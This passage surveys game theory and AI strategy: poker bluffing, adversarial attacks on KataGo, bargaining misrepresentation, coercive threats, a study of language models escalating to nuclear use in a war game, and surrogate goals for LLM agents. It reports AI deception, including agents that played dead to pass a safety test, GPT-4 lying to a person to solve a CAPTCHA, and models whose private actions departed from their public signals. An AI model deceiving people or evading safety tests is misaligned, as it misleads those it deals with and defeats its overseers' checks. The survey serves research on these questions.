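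The program's gains, unlike its safety, depended on how much it had learned. Of 12 opponents who deviated slightly everywhere, it began exploiting one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained almost nothing in 800 hands. Guaranteeing safety also requires searching the whole game for the worst reply, which took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc but is infeasible in full-size poker.

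In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to adapt to its opponents without any such check. It learned to predict the actions of 50 artificial Leduc players, and then to depart further from equilibrium play against more exploitable opponents. Against 12 new opponents, it earned on average 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of bet size) more per hand than equilibrium play did on the same deals. Much of this came from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against a player who seldom folds.

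They call the network nearly as safe as equilibrium play because, against an equilibrium opponent, it lost only 0.05 a hand more than an equilibrium player did. This is weak evidence of safety, because always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. A worst-case test needs an opponent who tries to find the network's weaknesses.

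### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

Go, like chess, has no hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists, but nobody has found it. The strongest programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, which does not show how they would do against an opponent built to beat them. To test this, researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, so its response model was nearly perfect. It won almost every game against KataGo, although it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger in time. Strong human players learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

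Defenders then trained programs on positions of this kind, ran repeated rounds of attack and defence, and tried a different network design. Some of these measures stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which found variations on the same trick. So a program can beat every human who plays normally and still be very exploitable. The same could be true of Ataraxos, since a human champion cannot search for weaknesses as thoroughly as an attacker with a copy of its network could.

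An attacker needs access to the program, or a great many games against it, to build such a good model. A large game can also require too much computation, even when the opponent looks only one move ahead. A planner that looks a few moves ahead and assumes perfect play after that will also miss any mistake the opponent makes later. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, extended the model of the opponent's responses past that point and more than doubled the planner's earnings against opponents who made these late mistakes in poker and Battleship.

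### What carries over to bargaining

Equilibrium play keeps its guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game because an opponent who plays perfectly is already the worst case. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) explain in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that if such a game has several equilibria, it does not matter which one each player follows, because one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. This fails in Chicken, where the drivers crash if each follows the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that equilibrium play has no compelling justification outside two-player zero-sum games, although the counting method still works in those other games.

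A bargainer can still guarantee itself a minimum, which in the wage dispute is its outside option. Milec and colleagues point out that hedging against a worst-case opponent doesn't require knowing the opponent's preferences, so it works in general-sum games too. But in those games it can lead to bad choices. Suppose the firm's model predicts a small strike fund, so that the union will accept either 35 or 55. The firm hedges by assuming that the union follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise strikes at any offer, the worst response for the firm. Offering 35 is then worth 20 + 45*p* to the firm and offering 55 is worth 20 + 25*p*, so the firm offers 35 however little it trusts the model. But the real danger is still a large fund, as in the earlier example, and if that is as likely as a small one, the firm should offer 55.

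If its model is wrong, the firm should therefore assume that the counterparty pursues its own interests, while allowing for not knowing exactly what those are. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) partly does this by assuming that opponents follow the model with some probability and otherwise play their own best response. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, let the planner set both its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will tolerate. Risking only what the opponent has given away through mistakes is harder to adapt to bargaining, because a mistake there may give nothing to the other side. If the union strikes over an offer it should have accepted, the firm loses 45 as well.

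A bargainer can also use what it learns about its counterparty to make both sides better off, which is impossible in two-player poker. Suppose a firm learns from past contracts that its workers value fixed rotas at 10, and that the rotas would cost the firm 4. Adding them to the contract that gives the union 35 and the firm 65 creates 6 of new value. If the firm cuts pay by 7 in exchange, the union ends with 38 and the firm with 68. If it cuts pay by 14, the union ends with 31 and the firm with 75, and the union would still rather sign than strike. The firm uses the same model of the union's responses in both cases, and a language model that knew its counterparty's preferences would have the same choice.

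Being predictable can help or hurt the union, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player gains nothing by letting the opponent see its habits. If the union's record shows that it will trade pay for fixed rotas, the firm is more likely to offer that trade. But if the record also shows that the union has always settled for 31, the firm has little reason to offer 38.

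## Bluffing and misrepresentation as rational play

The union in the wage dispute has a reason to make its strike fund look large even if it does not enjoy deceiving anyone. In some games, including a form of poker small enough to solve by hand, the payoffs alone make some misleading play part of any good strategy.

### Three-card poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn simplified poker enough to analyse it completely. He disagreed with people who thought bluffing and the game's other psychological aspects put it beyond the reach of mathematics. In his version, two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Nobody sees the third card. Player one passes or bets one more chip. If player one bets, player two either calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). If player one passes,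 player two can pass or bet, and player one must call or fold if player two bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on training a poker program to exploit weak play, lists the equilibrium strategies as a benchmark. Player one has one such strategy for each value of the parameter *a* between 0 and 1/3.

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player one, opening | bet with probability *a* | pass | bet with probability 3*a* |
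| Player one, facing a bet after passing | fold | call with probability 1/3 + *a* | call |
| Player two, after a pass | bet with probability 1/3 | pass | bet |
| Player two, facing a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack cannot win if the other player calls. The rate of bluffing follows from the chips at stake. Suppose player two holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if player one has the jack and loses 2 if player one has the king. Calling is therefore 3 chips better than folding against a jack and 1 chip worse against a king, so the two choices are equally good when one bet in four is a bluff. Player one gets that proportion by betting kings three times as often as jacks. Similarly, if player two calls with a third of its queens, player one loses 1 chip on average with the jack whether it bets or passes.

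When both sides play this way, player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because they have to act first.

Suppose player one bets every king and never bluffs. Player two soon learns to fold every queen, so the kings win only the chip already in the pot. Even if player one plays the rest of its strategy as well as possible, it loses an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice as much as before. Never bluffing hurts player two more, turning an average gain of 1/18 into a loss of 1/18. Bluffing with the jack can help even if the bluffs themselves gain nothing, because it makes the other player call when the bettor has the king.

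Player one can avoid bluffing without lowering their expected payoff only by setting *a* to 0, which means never opening with a bet. This is still deceptive, because passing with a king hides a strong hand. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), which solves versions of the game with larger decks, also notes that the equilibrium strategies contain deceptive elements.

The same balance holds in other betting situations. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* considers a player who may bet 1 into a pot of *m*, and who appears to have the better hand with probability *P*. The rates are

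bluff on this share of losing hands = (1/(1 + *m*)) × (*P*/(1 − *P*))

call with this probability = *m*/(1 + *m*)

With a pot of 1 and *P* = 1/4, the player should bluff on a sixth of its losing hands, and the opponent should call half the time. As the pot grows, the player should bluff less often and the opponent should call more often.

### Shading a price

Misrepresentation can be rational in bargaining even though, unlike in poker, both sides can gain. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson showed this in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* for a simple rule called a double auction. A buyer values a machine at *v* and a seller values it at *c*. Each knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions of pounds, say). Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's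 ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the machine.

Take a buyer with *v* = 0.8 who faces a seller who always asks for exactly *c*. Bidding an honest 0.8 earns the buyer 0.16 on average, and bidding 0.53 earns 0.21. The lower bid brings down the price in every trade that still goes through, and the trades it loses are the ones on which the buyer would have made least. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than *c*. In equilibrium,

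buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

A buyer with *v* = 0.8 bids 0.62, a seller with *c* = 0.3 asks 0.45, and they trade at 0.53. But if *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the bid is 0.48 and the ask is 0.52, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. Setting the bid equal to the ask shows that they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Their expected combined gain is 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with 1/6, or about 0.167, if both were fully honest. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16 per cent of the total gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

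These misstatements need not deceive anyone. Each formula assigns a different price to each value, so a seller who later saw a bid of 0.62 could work out that the buyer's value was 0.8. But neither side gains by being the only one to stop, because a buyer who bid honestly while the seller kept inflating its price would pay more.

### Why no procedure saves every deal

A better bargaining rule might seem to be the answer. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue all the lost deals under four conditions:

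1. Each party's value is private, independent of the other's, and can fall anywhere within some continuous range.
2. The two ranges overlap, so that neither party can be sure a deal is worth making.
3. Neither party has to take part if it expects to lose.
4. Nobody outside the bargain adds money.

No bargaining procedure then has an equilibrium in which the two trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*, and only then.

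To cover every possible procedure at once, they used the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a broker could privately ask both parties for their true values and then make the moves that each would have made. Neither party would gain by lying to the broker, because the lie would only lead the broker to make moves that the party could have made itself, and in equilibrium no other moves would have left it better off. It is therefore enough to study brokers with whom each party does best by being honest. For the double auction, that broker lets the two trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, at a price of (*v* + *c* + 1/2)/3.

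Both parties are honest with this broker, yet they lose exactly the same deals. The theorem therefore leaves a choice between a procedure that gives people a reason to misstate their values and one that keeps them honest by rejecting some deals that would have benefited both.

A broker could get honest reports and every worthwhile trade by charging the buyer *c* and paying the seller *v*. Neither party's report would affect its own price, so neither would gain by shading it. But each party would gain the full *v* − *c*, so the broker would have to put in *v* − *c* for every trade. That comes to 1/6 on average, as much as the whole gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

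They also show that the double auction's expected gain from trade, 9/64, is the most any unsubsidised procedure can achieve when both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A profit-maximising broker who controlled the trade would allow fewer deals, only those in which *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2.

The result does not hold if everyone knows that the buyer values the machine more than the seller does, since a fixed price between their two ranges of possible values then always produces a sale. The wage dispute is similar, because a contract is always worth more to the two sides together than a strike. The firm can always get a contract by offering 55, and a strike happens only if it risks offering 35.

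Whether honesty is optimal also depends on who owns the item at the start. In an example from Ohio State University lecture notes, each party starts with half of the item. Both report their values, and the one with the higher report buys the other's half for a third of that report. Honesty is then optimal, and the item always goes to whoever values it more. A party that does not know whether it will buy or sell has as much to lose by exaggerating as by understating. Efficient trade is also possible without shared ownership. The impossibility result assumes that a pound is worth the same to a party however rich it is. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that, without this assumption, two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

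### How much talk can convey

In the double auction, a party that misstates its value risks losing the deal. Much of what bargainers tell each other carries no such risk and is known as cheap talk. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of how much information such talk can convey.

Suppose a shop steward knows how much the members would fight for, and a union leader has to decide how much to demand. The best demand for the leader is *t*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The steward always wants *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* measures how far their interests diverge. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual demand and the one they want.

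Even a small bias makes exact reports unsustainable. If the leader believed them, the steward would report *t* + *b*. The leader would learn to subtract *b*, the steward would then add more, and so on. Rough statements can still be credible. With *b* = 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the steward only calls the members' mood "low" (*t* below 0.13), "middling" (0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (above 0.47), and the leader demands the middle of the reported band, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The steward stays truthful because these demands are far enough apart that exaggerating would overshoot. For example, a steward with *t* = 0.10 would like a demand of 0.15, but saying "middling" would bring 0.30, which is further from 0.15 than the 0.07 from an honest "low".

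Each band is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The maximum number of bands is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

| Bias *b* | Most bands | Leader's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. With one band, the steward's words carry no information, and the leader does as well by ignoring them. As the bias shrinks, the steward can convey more information. The steward's statements in these equilibria are vague but not false, which is milder than bluffing with a jack. The model also has equilibria in which the leader ignores every message, however close their interests are, so shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it.

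### Bluffing in Libratus and DeepNash

Programs began to bluff well once they could compute good approximate equilibria for large games. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional players over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its developers gave it the rules but did not teach it to deceive, and it developed its strategy by playing against itself. A strategy close to equilibrium in poker has to include bluffs, as in Kuhn's game. Pluribus, a later program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon, also bluffed human players into folding.

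The Stratego program DeepNash went further by doing without lookahead. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it purely by self-play. Ordinary self-play tends to cycle in games like this. If one side stops bluffing, the other learns to ignore the possibility of a bluff, and bluffing works again. Their method damps the cycle in three steps.

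1. Start from a reference strategy, and adjust the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for choosing a move more often than the reference does, and collects a bonus when its opponent does so.
2. Let both sides learn in the adjusted game until their strategies settle.
3. Make the settled strategies the new reference, and repeat.

In theory, the strategies DeepNash settles on in successive rounds of training approach an equilibrium of the original game. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games site, which put it third in the site's rankings.

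In one match, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece worth 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent steered the Scout towards a Spy, the one movable piece that beats a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 about in the open, and the opponent took this for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. DeepNash also passed up a chance to capture a 6 with its 9, which would have revealed the 9. After losing a 7 and an 8 but keeping its pieces hidden, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won.

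Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe DeepNash's moves that way. DeepNash had no explicit model of what its opponent's hidden pieces might be, whereas Ataraxos samples possible hidden pieces before every move. DeepNash's training produced a strategy in which weak pieces sometimes move like strong ones, and that was enough to mislead people. So a program can deceive without estimating what the other side thinks, even though that seems to be the part of foresight most necessary for deception.

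### From bluffs to lies

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, treat bluffing in games as one case of a wider danger. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. They ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human, leaving aside whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. Their examples include Pluribus's bluffs, the feints of AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, and the lies Cicero told its allies in the board game *Diplomacy*. They want regulators to class any system capable of deception as high-risk or worse, including systems built for a single game.

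The objection is that a poker bluff does not deceive in this sense, at least not at equilibrium. When player two holds the queen and faces a bet, player two should think there is a one in four chance that the bettor has the jack, which is how often the bettor does. Player two has therefore already allowed for the bluffs. Lying to someone who expects honesty is different. Suppose player two assumes that player one never bluffs, and so folds every queen, but otherwise plays well. If player one bets every king, bluffing with every jack wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, while never bluffing loses 1/9. Against an equilibrium player two, the jack loses 1 chip on average whether player one bluffs or not, so all the profit from the bluffs comes from player two's misplaced trust.

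An equilibrium player doesn't seek that profit and bluffs with at most a third of its jacks, however trusting its opponent is. To take full advantage of that trust, it would need a model of how its opponent responds and a reason to exploit it, and DeepNash has neither. DeepNash also can't apply its bluffing habits outside Stratego, and it has no language to lie with.

Park and colleagues have a good reply to some of this. A learner that chooses its signals by the reward they bring has no way to distinguish an opponent from someone who trusts it. If it can adapt, one would expect it to lie more when it is trusted, because trust makes lying more rewarding. One of their examples illustrates this. In an experiment on digital evolution, researchers removed variants that replicated too fast in a safety test, and the agents evolved to play dead during the test. The researchers were not playing a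 game against the agents and had not planned for bluffs. In another example, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) by claiming to have a vision disability.

These cases are good evidence that deception is more than a quirk of card games. They are weaker evidence that bluffing in games leads to lying elsewhere, because each comes from a different system and GPT-4 is not a game-playing program. They point to a common cause, in that each system learned or reasoned its way to whatever signal served its objective. That is a reason to worry about the objective and about who receives the signals, and much less of a reason to worry about a Stratego program.

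The two views also differ over how easily deception could be discouraged. Suppose player one must pay a fine of half a chip whenever a call exposes its bluff. Against a player two who calls with a third of its queens, bluffing with a jack now loses 1.33 chips on average and passing loses 1, so player one stops bluffing. Against a player two who trusts every bet and folds every queen, the bluff loses only 0.75 on average, so player one keeps bluffing. A fine above one chip would stop the bluff against either opponent, since player two always calls with the king. Outside poker, there may be no one who is certain to challenge a lie, and a person who believes it has little reason to check it.

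## Threats and coercive bargaining

A party can also gain without bluffing, by truthfully stating the harm it will do if refused. In the earlier example with three deals, A gave up 1 to cut B's outside option before making an offer. A could instead announce that it will make the cut if B refuses deal Z. If B believes this, B accepts, and A gets 8 without giving up the 1.

### The price of a threat

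Nash's 1950 bargaining theory took the outside options as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) let the parties choose them in a four-step model.

1. Each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail.
2. Each tells the other, and from then on cannot go back on it.
3. Each side states how much it demands.
4. If some deal meets both demands, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

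Suppose that the two sides can divide a total of S if they agree, and that they get d1 and d2 if they carry out their threats. The Nash bargaining solution gives each side its threat payoff plus half of what an agreement would add, so side 1 receives

d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2

With S = 10 and no threats, d1 and d2 are both 0 and each side gets 5. If side 1 threatens an action that would reduce its own payoff by 1 and side 2's by 4, then d1 is −1 and d2 is −4, so side 1 gets (10 − 1 + 4)/2 = 6.5 and side 2 gets 3.5. Side 1 never carries out the threat, and the total is still 10.

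In the wage dispute the formula gives the union (100 + 30 − 20)/2 = 55, as the mediator proposed. If the firm could commit to keeping strikers out of casual work, which would cost the firm 4 and the union 10, the union would get (100 + 20 − 16)/2 = 52.

The split depends only on the difference between d1 and d2, the two sides' payoffs if talks fail. A threat that would lower side 1's payoff by 50 and side 2's by 53 is therefore worth as much to side 1 as one that would lower them by 0 and 3, so in this model side 1 has no reason to avoid ruinous threats. Choosing threats is also a zero-sum game, even though the bargain as a whole is general-sum. A selfish planner chooses the same threats as a rivalrous one, because a bigger lead over the other side if talks fail brings a bigger share if they succeed.

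Side 2 can make threats too. If carrying out its threat would lower side 1's payoff by 3 and its own by 2, then when both sides threaten, d1 is −4, d2 is −6, and side 1 gets 6. Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies the idea to agents that cannot interact, notes that Nash proved his two-player model always has exactly one equilibrium pair of threat payoffs.

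### Threats that nobody would carry out

The second step assumes that side 1 would carry out its threat. But if side 2 refuses, side 1 would lose 1 by doing the harm and gain nothing, so it would rather do nothing. Side 2 can foresee this and ignore the threat.

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten turned this point into a stricter definition of equilibrium. Suppose side 2's strategy is to give in, and side 1's is to carry out the threat if side 2 refuses. This is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because side 2 would lose by refusing, and side 1 has no reason to change its strategy when side 2 never refuses. Selten also required each strategy to be a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Side 1's strategy fails this requirement, because its best response to a refusal is to do nothing. Backward induction applies the same test, so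 side 1 gets only 5 if it has no way to bind itself.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how a party can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. Suppose side 1 deposits 2 with a third party, who will keep the money if side 2 refuses side 1's demand and side 1 doesn't carry out its threat. After a refusal, side 1 would lose 2 by backing down but only 1 by carrying out the threat, so the threat is credible. If side 2 gives in, side 1 gets its deposit back. As with any commitment, side 2 has to know about the deposit for it to work. Schelling also considered threats too terrible for anyone to carry out deliberately, such as nuclear war. A state can still threaten to let events get out of hand by taking steps that raise the risk of an accident.

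Reputation can also make threats credible, since people may not believe a party tomorrow if it backs down today. Selten showed in 1978 that this can fail if everyone reasons perfectly. In his example, a chain store with branches in 20 towns threatens a price war against any competitor that opens nearby. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. Fighting in the 19th town therefore wouldn't deter the last competitor, so the store gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Selten doubted that sensible managers would behave like this. Later models showed that the store's reputation is worth defending if competitors suspect even slightly that it likes price wars.

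### Racing to commit

Both sides can use commitment. Suppose two parties are dividing 10, and each can bind itself to accept no less than 8. If only one does so, the other's best response is to take the remaining 2. If neither does, they get 5 each, and if both do, there is no deal and they get nothing. This is again a game of Chicken, in which each side wants to commit first and so has a reason to hurry, perhaps before it knows what the other wants or whether the other has already committed. If they must choose at the same moment, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.6. Both then commit 36 per cent of the time, and each gets 3.2 on average.

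Foresight can be a disadvantage in a race to commit. Committing is safe against a side that watches for commitments and responds sensibly, but dangerous against a side that does not check for them. A planner may therefore do better to commit before it examines the other side's position, whereas lookahead usually involves examining that position first.

Real bargainers can also choose intermediate levels of toughness. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), both sides choose how tough to be at the same time, and greater toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. The only equilibrium is an even split, unless one side is more averse to risk, in which case that side gets less. For example, if each side's share is its toughness divided by the total, and the chance of breakdown is one twelfth of the total, each side chooses a toughness of 3. They split evenly when they agree,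 as two gentle bargainers would, but talks break down half the time.

DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), worry that AI systems bargaining for people could clash in this way. They study programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands are incompatible. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers a program that is willing to accept as little as the player would get from its worst efficient deal. In the example above, each side would then get at least 2 from a clash instead of nothing. This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how the players or their delegates act that leaves everyone at least as well off however the original game would have gone.

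### Making, judging and resisting

Carrying out the earlier threat would lower side 1's payoff by 1 and side 2's by 4. In this example, if side 2 refuses and side 1 backs down, they settle for 5 each.

- To decide whether to make the threat, side 1 must estimate the probability *p* that side 2 will give in. If side 1 has bound itself to follow through, it expects 6.5*p* − (1 − *p*), which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.8.
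- To judge the threat, side 2 must estimate the probability *q* that side 1 will carry it out. Refusing is worth 5 − 9*q*, so side 2 should give in, and accept 3.5, only if *q* is above 1/6.
- To resist the threat, side 2 must foresee it and change side 1's calculation before side 1 commits. It could bind itself to refuse, which makes *p* zero, or insure itself so that the harm falls from 4 to 1, which brings the split back to 5 each.

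Each of these requires predicting what the other side will do after a refusal. The two estimates also depend on each other, because side 2's willingness to give in depends on its estimate of *q*, and side 1 knows this. A planner that could not work out how to coerce anyone would also struggle to tell a serious threat from an empty one. Developers therefore cannot remove the foresight behind threats without making their system easier to threaten, but they may be able to make it unwilling to use that foresight aggressively.

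### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models handle threats by having them lead two fictional nuclear powers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against itself. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, publicly signaled what it intended, and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these options from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

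The table gives the share of actions that came within 50 points of the signal, and the wins against other models.

| Model | Matched signal | Went further | Fell short | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

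Payne treats these gaps between signals and actions as deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but between 200 and 500 points it 70 per cent of the time went further than it had announced. A patient deceiver would behave this way, building trust while little is at stake.

There are two problems with this reading. According to Payne's description of the turn order, a rival saw each signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A signal could therefore affect a model's reputation but could not mislead anyone about that turn's move. The game also included random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and these count as gaps between signal and action. In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 lulls its rival for 18 turns, then signals and chooses a limited nuclear campaign, which an accident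 turns into all-out war. Accidents affected 46 moves, so they may explain some of the gaps but not most.

In games with deadlines, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, and the share of its games in which it used at least a tactical nuclear weapon rose from 17 per cent to 100 per cent. At the end of one game it reasoned that it was behind, that no turns remained, and that it would certainly lose without nuclear use. Its rivals had predicted its responses from its earlier restraint, and their predictions failed when its incentives changed. In one game Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It read GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as weakness and predicted that it would go no further than a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

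Rivals lowered their level of conflict on the next turn after only 77 (27 per cent) of 285 explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threats, and after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73 per cent of cases include rivals who stayed at the same level. He also does not compare these turns with turns on which nobody made a threat, so it is unclear from these figures whether threats made rivals more or less likely to back down. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and did not back up many of them, so the overall rate mostly reflects how rivals treated one model.

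### What 21 games can show

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. The 329 turns do not make up for this, because turns within a game depend on each other. Even so, the deadline effect is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against the other models, all among the eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in games with deadlines about 3 per cent of the time.

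It is much less clear that the deadlines caused the change. Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, and says he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. One deadline scenario warned of regime destruction and told the models that "all options must be considered". Another told them that survival required nuclear action before the opponent's attack. A model that escalates after reading such instructions may be responding to them as much as to the time limit. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to run each scenario with and without a deadline.

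Other work suggests that prompt wording matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that changing the country a model acted for, or adding framing sentences to the prompt, affected how often it chose nuclear options, by amounts that varied between models. Most models chose them most often when acting for North Korea, while Claude did so more often for France and Pakistan. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English and asks whether models show more restraint in other languages.

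The scoring also rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the higher level, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds alarming. But a side that conceded could only lose ground, since the rules offered no settlement that left both sides better off. Real wars destroy things both sides want, which leaves room for such a settlement.

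Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, the game also scored a threat against cities as 850 points, so the threat could win territory even if the rival ignored it. In Nash's model, by contrast, a threat has value only because of how the other side responds. Payne's games show that these models could reason fluently about credibility and reputation, and that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The games are weaker evidence about coercive bargaining, because the models had nothing to bargain over. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, as Payne expected.

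### Deflecting a threat

A planner that expects threats can prepare so that they do less damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to do this, which Tobias Baumann described in 2017. Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business, and Alice may threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless the agent leaves the local market.

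1. Bob works out the threat that Alice is likely to make and what it would cost her, in this case $100 for the adverts.
2. He picks another action that would cost Alice the same but would not hurt him, such as burning $100 of her own money.
3. He gives his agent a surrogate goal, which is to care about preventing the burning exactly as much as it cares about preventing the adverts. He also makes sure that Alice can tell that the goal is real.
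4. Alice can now threaten to burn her money, and the agent gives in as often as it would have done to the adverts.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

This does not stop the coercion. In Nash's example, side 1 would threaten to burn 1, side 2's agent would respond as if it stood to lose 4, and the split would still be 6.5 and 3.5. The benefit is that if the talks fail, the two sides end with −1 and 0 instead of −1 and −4.

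Oesterheld and colleagues say that, unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal does not harm the threatener. A threatener who expected to lose by it would ignore the surrogate and make the real threat. If the market is worth $300 to Alice, the agent gives in half the time, and either threat costs her $100 to carry out, then both threats are worth 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = $100 to her, and the surrogate does not harm her. But if the adverts also brought her $40 of new business whenever she ran them, the real threat would be worth $120, and she would lose $20 by switching to the surrogate. Bob can fix this by setting the amount to burn at $60, if he knows about the $40. It is harder to compensate a rival who values Bob's losses for their own sake, or one who wants future targets to see a ruined business.

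The claim also requires the agent to give in as often as before, but once a refusal does Bob no harm, he would like his agent to refuse every time. If it gives in only 40 per cent of the time, the surrogate threat is worth $60 to Alice and she is better off with the adverts. She therefore has to be able to check how the agent will behave. Even if she can, she gains nothing by switching to the surrogate threat, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. That would leave Alice worse off if she had not noticed the surrogate goal.

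Surrogate goals could also leave Bob worse off. Many people who would hesitate to ruin a business might be willing to threaten to burn their own money, and the law may treat the two threats differently. If Bob received more threats as a result, he would give in more often, and the losses from giving in could outweigh the harm he avoided.

### Testing surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can be made to treat the two kinds of threat alike, a simpler question than how threateners respond, which they did not test. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each has an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods, sampling each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

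1. **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning** (further training on examples) teaches the model to answer the surrogate threat as it would answer the ordinary one.
3. **Three steps** uses separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation. The last prompt does not mention surrogate goals, so the model cannot reason that the threat is harmless.
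4. **Three steps with a trained translator** is the same, except that the model doing the translation has been fine-tuned for it.

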